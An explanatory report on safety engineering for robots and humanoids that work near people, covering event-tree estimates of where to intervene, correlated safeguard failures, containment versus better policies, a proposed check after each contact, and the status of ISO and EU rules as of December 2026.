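Recovery is the right response when the robot can tell what has changed, the objects are intact, and a failed attempt would leave things roughly as they were. A failed grasp of a bowl on a bare counter meets these conditions. The robot should try again only if nobody is within reach of the arm or of anything it might knock over, and it should give up after a few tries, because repeated failure suggests it has misunderstood the scene.

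Limiting the motion is the right response when the task still makes sense and the danger comes from how the robot moves. An example is a robot that has to reach past a vase whose position is known accurately. If the position is uncertain, low speed and low force are more dependable than a planned detour. The limits should also stay on during recovery, when the policy is least reliable.

The robot should stop when it doesn't understand the situation and the situation won't get worse by itself. The glass resting against the plate is such a case, as long as the gripper hasn't lifted anything. The robot should hold still and call the person, who can move the glass in a few seconds.

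Once the glass plate is in the air, holding still no longer removes the danger, because the glass is under strain and may slip or break. The arm should slowly lower the plate to the nearest clear spot away from the person, then stop. A humanoid holding the plate has to keep its balance controller running throughout, and should cut its power only after putting down the plate and lowering itself to the floor.

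## Where in the chain to intervene

A designer with a limited budget must choose where to intervene between error and harm. An event tree, which multiplies probabilities along a chain of events, helps compare the options. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Probability | Tasks left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot makes an initial error | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Nothing notices the error | 0.8 | 800 |
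| Dangerous contact follows | 0.05 | 40 |
| A person is within reach | 0.1 | 4 |
| Nothing stops the robot in time | 0.5 | 2 |

Two tasks in 10,000 end in harm. The tree counts every noticed error as harmless, which is optimistic because a botched recovery can also hurt someone.

If changing one link leaves the others unchanged, halving any of the five probabilities halves the harm. Halving a robot's error rate, for example, reduces harm as much as halving how often it works near people. The tree alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one link over another. The choice depends on how difficult or expensive each halving is, how much time a safeguard has to act, and whether safeguards fail together.

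Some of these numbers are much harder to halve than others. Cutting the share of unnoticed errors from 0.8 to 0.4 means catching 60% of errors instead of 20%, which a simple grasp sensor might achieve if most errors are failed grasps. Halving the last number means stopping the robot in 75% of emergencies instead of 50%, which is harder because some of those emergencies last a fraction of a second.

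Early safeguards also have more real problems to catch. Only 4 tasks in 10,000 need the final stop, so if it triggers falsely in 1% of the others, it causes about 100 unnecessary stops for at most 4 necessary ones. The same 10,000 tasks include 1,000 errors that a check after each contact could catch. If each task involves five contacts and the check wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, it raises about 490 false alarms for up to 1,000 correct ones.

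Most errors that an early check catches would not have hurt anyone, since only 40 of the 800 unnoticed errors lead to dangerous contact. But the others still ruin tasks, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for the check, whereas an emergency stop rarely helps a robot finish its work.

### Safeguards that fail together

The tree gives the stop a 0.5 probability of failing when the error has gone undetected. If the monitor and the stop use the same camera, though, water on the lens could disable both. If the stop fails whenever the monitor does, that probability rises to 1 and the rate of harm doubles to 4 in 10,000 tasks.

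The better the safeguards are, the more a false assumption of independence matters:

| Harms per million tasks | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses 80%, stop fails 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Monitor misses 10%, stop fails 10% | 5 | 50 |

Complete overlap is an extreme case. Reliability engineers often assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. If each safeguard fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

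βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 1.8% instead of the 1% that independence would give. With p = 0.01 and the same β, it gives 0.11% instead of 0.01%, about eleven times as much. Once the safeguards are fairly good, making them less alike helps more than improving each one.

A robot's policy, monitor and constraint layer often depend on the same cameras. If a transparent glass on a pale counter doesn't show up in the images, the policy can move the arm into it while the monitor computes a normal score and the constraint layer's list of obstacles omits the glass. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that checking any property of the physical world first requires perception, which usually means more AI that nobody has shown to be safe.

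A second camera helps against water on the lens but not against transparent glass. It also adds little if both cameras feed the same vision model. A force sensor in the wrist or a fixed limit on motor torque is a better backup because it fails for different reasons.

People can also make the links depend on each other. Someone who reaches into the scene moves objects and blocks the camera's view, so errors may be more common when a person is near. Suppose a person is within reach in a tenth of tasks, and the error rate is 0.3 in those tasks and about 0.08 in the rest. The average error rate is still about 0.1, but the rate of harm triples to 6 in 10,000 tasks. A company that measures its error rate in an empty test kitchen would miss this increase.

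### Better policies, containment or restricted use

Some argue that developers should make policies so capable that errors are rare or the robot corrects them itself. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports a version of this view from Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells training data services. Cass argues that robots need to learn from every failure and unexpected situation, as self-driving cars do after more than a decade and billions of dollars of investment. On this view, a robot that has to fall back on collision avoidance went wrong earlier in its decision-making. iMerit would profit from such an effort, but Cass concedes that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems it requires.

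Better policies can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. No force limit or minimum distance would prevent that, but a policy or planner that recognized the situation as dangerous would.

The main problem is how much policies would have to improve. To get from 200 harms per million tasks to one by this route alone, errors would have to become 200 times rarer, falling to one in 2,000 tasks. RECAP, Physical Intelligence's practice method, roughly halved the failure rate, and a 200-fold reduction would take between seven and eight halvings.

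Proving that a policy is good enough is also slow. If a robot completes n tasks without harming anyone, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million harmless tasks in realistic conditions, and the count may have to restart for each new version of the policy. Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation with its Digit robots, according to Claims Journal, but the models before Digit 5 had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence about working next to people.

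A different approach is to treat every policy as untrustworthy and contain it with conventional safety engineering. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says robots need "cooperative safety", the ability to work close to people, and Digit 5 has a separate safety control mechanism for this. The AEGIS constraint layer from Hu and colleagues is similar in that it leaves the policy unchanged. A limit on force works the same way whichever version of the policy is running, so engineers don't have to prove its safety again after every update.

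Containment is hardest to apply to robots whose job is to touch things. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes an objection to robots that stop whenever a person comes near, on the grounds that a humanoid is valuable because it touches things. Alt and colleagues add that safety for self-driving cars centers on avoiding collisions, while most physical tasks require contact. They claim that current standards therefore push most contact tasks behind fences. That claim is too strong for slow, light arms, since collaborative robots with limited force usually work without fences, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The claim is more convincing for a robot that carries knives or boiling water, because even gentle contact can injure someone.

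The most cautious option is to restrict where robots work and who may be near them. Diez also supports a mild form of this, saying that "the path to getting to the home is through industry." Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM also starts with the setting. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he argues that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines and do not cover risks such as loss of balance and untrained users.

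Keeping people out of a robot's reach doesn't depend on a camera or a model working correctly. If it works, the fourth number in the tree falls to almost zero, and the other four hardly matter for injuries. But it takes up space and makes the robot less useful. Diez objects that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those are feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square meters. Fences also fail when someone has to go inside, as the many deaths during maintenance show. In a home, the people who would benefit most from a robot, such as those who can't get out of bed, are the least able to leave the room while it works.

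### Checking before the next committed movement

These approaches are compatible, but a designer still has to decide where to put the most effort. The best place is probably just after each time the robot touches something. The robot would check what the contact did before making a movement it can't easily undo, such as lifting, pouring, or carrying something past a person. It would keep its speed and force low until the check passes, and an independent system could bring the robot to a safe state if the check is wrong.

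The main argument for intervening after the gripper makes contact but before the plate is in the air is that the robot still has time to look again or call someone. Before contact, a bad prediction has not changed the scene, and once the plate is in the air, the robot has seconds or less. Policies also recover much more often early in a failure than after it, and a check at this point keeps a false entry out of the planner's log.

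A backup that does not use the result of the check is essential because the check and the speed limit can fail together. If the check wrongly passes the grasp, the limit comes off and the robot swings the wedged glass past the person at full speed. Suppose the check lowers the share of errors in the tree that go unnoticed from 0.8 to 0.3. The harm then falls from 2 to 0.75 in 10,000 tasks, but the temporary speed limit does little to reduce it further because the remaining errors have already passed the check. If a backup with its own sensor then stops the robot in 75% of the remaining emergencies instead of 50%, the harm falls to about 0.4.

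The Cruise crash supports this placement but also shows its weak point. The taxi stopped right after the contact, then drove on because its software had misread the collision. A check adds little safety if it repeats the original misreading, so a remote operator's approval would have been a more independent check.

Advocates of better policies could reasonably argue that the check is a temporary fix. If errors fell to one in 2,000 tasks, a check with a 1% false alarm rate, run on five contacts per task, would raise about 100 false alarms for each real error. Designers would then need a much more precise check, or would have to reserve it for contacts near people. Today's policies make errors far more often than that. Even with the check, a robot still needs a capable policy, because the check can detect the glass but can't set it aside.

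Containment, such as a light, slow, padded arm, may make the check unnecessary for blunt contact. The check is more useful for dangers that a force limit doesn't cover, such as broken glass or a pot with a loose handle. Restriction can apply to single movements. The robot can wait to lift the plate until the person has stepped back, which limits its work much less than a fence would.

The check makes the robot slower. Suppose a one-minute task has five contacts, each check takes half a second, and each false alarm delays the robot by five seconds. The checks add 2.5 seconds per task, and if 1% of them raise false alarms, those add another quarter of a second on average. If the robot also covers the first 10 centimeters after each contact at 0.1 meters per second instead of 0.5, that adds 4 seconds. The task then takes about 11% longer, which is acceptable for clearing a table but a significant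 loss of throughput in a warehouse. False alarms would also interrupt about one task in twenty, and annoyed owners may switch the check off.

It also misses several kinds of accident:

- The first contact can itself do the harm, as when a glass shatters in someone's hand or a car hits a pedestrian.
- There may be no error to find. The humanoid that kicked a child was reportedly working as intended.
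- The robot may not register the contact, for example when its elbow pushes a vase.
- Wiping and scrubbing involve constant contact, so there is no natural moment to pause.
- Some damage shows only later, such as a crack in a glass that breaks when someone drinks from it.
- A walking robot can't wait in the middle of a step.

No experiment has tested whether this arrangement reduces injuries. If incident records showed that most injuries happen at first contact, the money would be better spent on lowering speeds and keeping machines farther from people.

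### What the rules require

Four sets of rules matter most for robots that work near people. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025 | Industrial robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, as of June 2026 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |
| ISO 13482, revised | Final draft, as of June 2026 | Service robots, including those for personal use |
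| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU |

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In September 2026, the European Commission listed ISO 10218:2025 under the old Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer who follows the standard can therefore presume that its robot meets the Directive's matching requirements. Germany's workplace safety institute, BAuA, confirms in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that the new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive in January 2027. The September listing does not by itself settle whether the presumption carries over. The United States has adopted the standard as R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*).

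The safety annex of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to first eliminate or minimize hazards through design, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and only then warn users. By this order, using a weaker motor takes priority over adding a check after contact. ISO 10218 is similar in that it allows very weak robots to have less reliable control functions.

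The annex requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, but neither set of rules limits how many errors a policy may make. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within a defined task and movement space. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation doesn't define this term, so it might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the far more common ones that learn beforehand. This matters because the European Parliament's summary lists self-evolving safety functions that use machine learning among the products that need an outside assessment. A company could probably avoid the question by leaving the safety functions to conventional sensors and limits.

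The annex doesn't explicitly require a robot to confirm that a grasp has worked. The closest requirement is that nothing the machine holds may fall or fly off. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations, and they must not run without it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. Under another provision, designers are to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which Uber expected of its operator in Tempe.

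ISO 10218 sets limits on force and pressure for dangerous contact and requires a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 250 millimeters per second. When people may be in reach, the Regulation lets makers of autonomous mobile machines choose between enclosing the area and equipping the machine to detect people, pets and obstacles, though a risk assessment can require both.

By default, ISO 10218 requires the protective stop, which sensors trigger, to be more reliable than the emergency stop, which a person triggers. The protective stop must reach performance level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c, which allows up to three times as many dangerous failures. This fits the Regulation, which treats emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. According to IBF Solutions, the standard now also requires a normal stop, which should not make the robot drop its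 load.

Balancing robots fit these rules badly. Under the annex, a power failure must not create a hazard, but a humanoid without power falls over. Where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, manufacturers only have to come as close as they can. ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap. The original proposal to ISO points out that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. The draft's scope, as described by ISO, excludes household robots and dangerous loads, and a second part on integrating the robots into a workplace will follow.

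The revised ISO 13482 is the most relevant standard for the kitchen robot. ISO describes it as covering personal use and the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. The Machinery Regulation exempts many electrical household appliances, so it may not apply to a kitchen robot.

European rules for the AI itself will take longer. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize the delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker and never brakes, leaving no record of why. Until the new requirements apply,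 manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

The Regulation's rule on records would help only partly. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that manufacturers can prove compliance to authorities. The rule gives an injured person no right to see the data.

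China may move faster on humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on December 2, 2026, the country's industry ministry announced plans for mandatory national standards on the robots' mechanical and electrical safety, as well as one on ethical design. The public has until December 9 to comment. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't yet impose requirements at any link in the chain.
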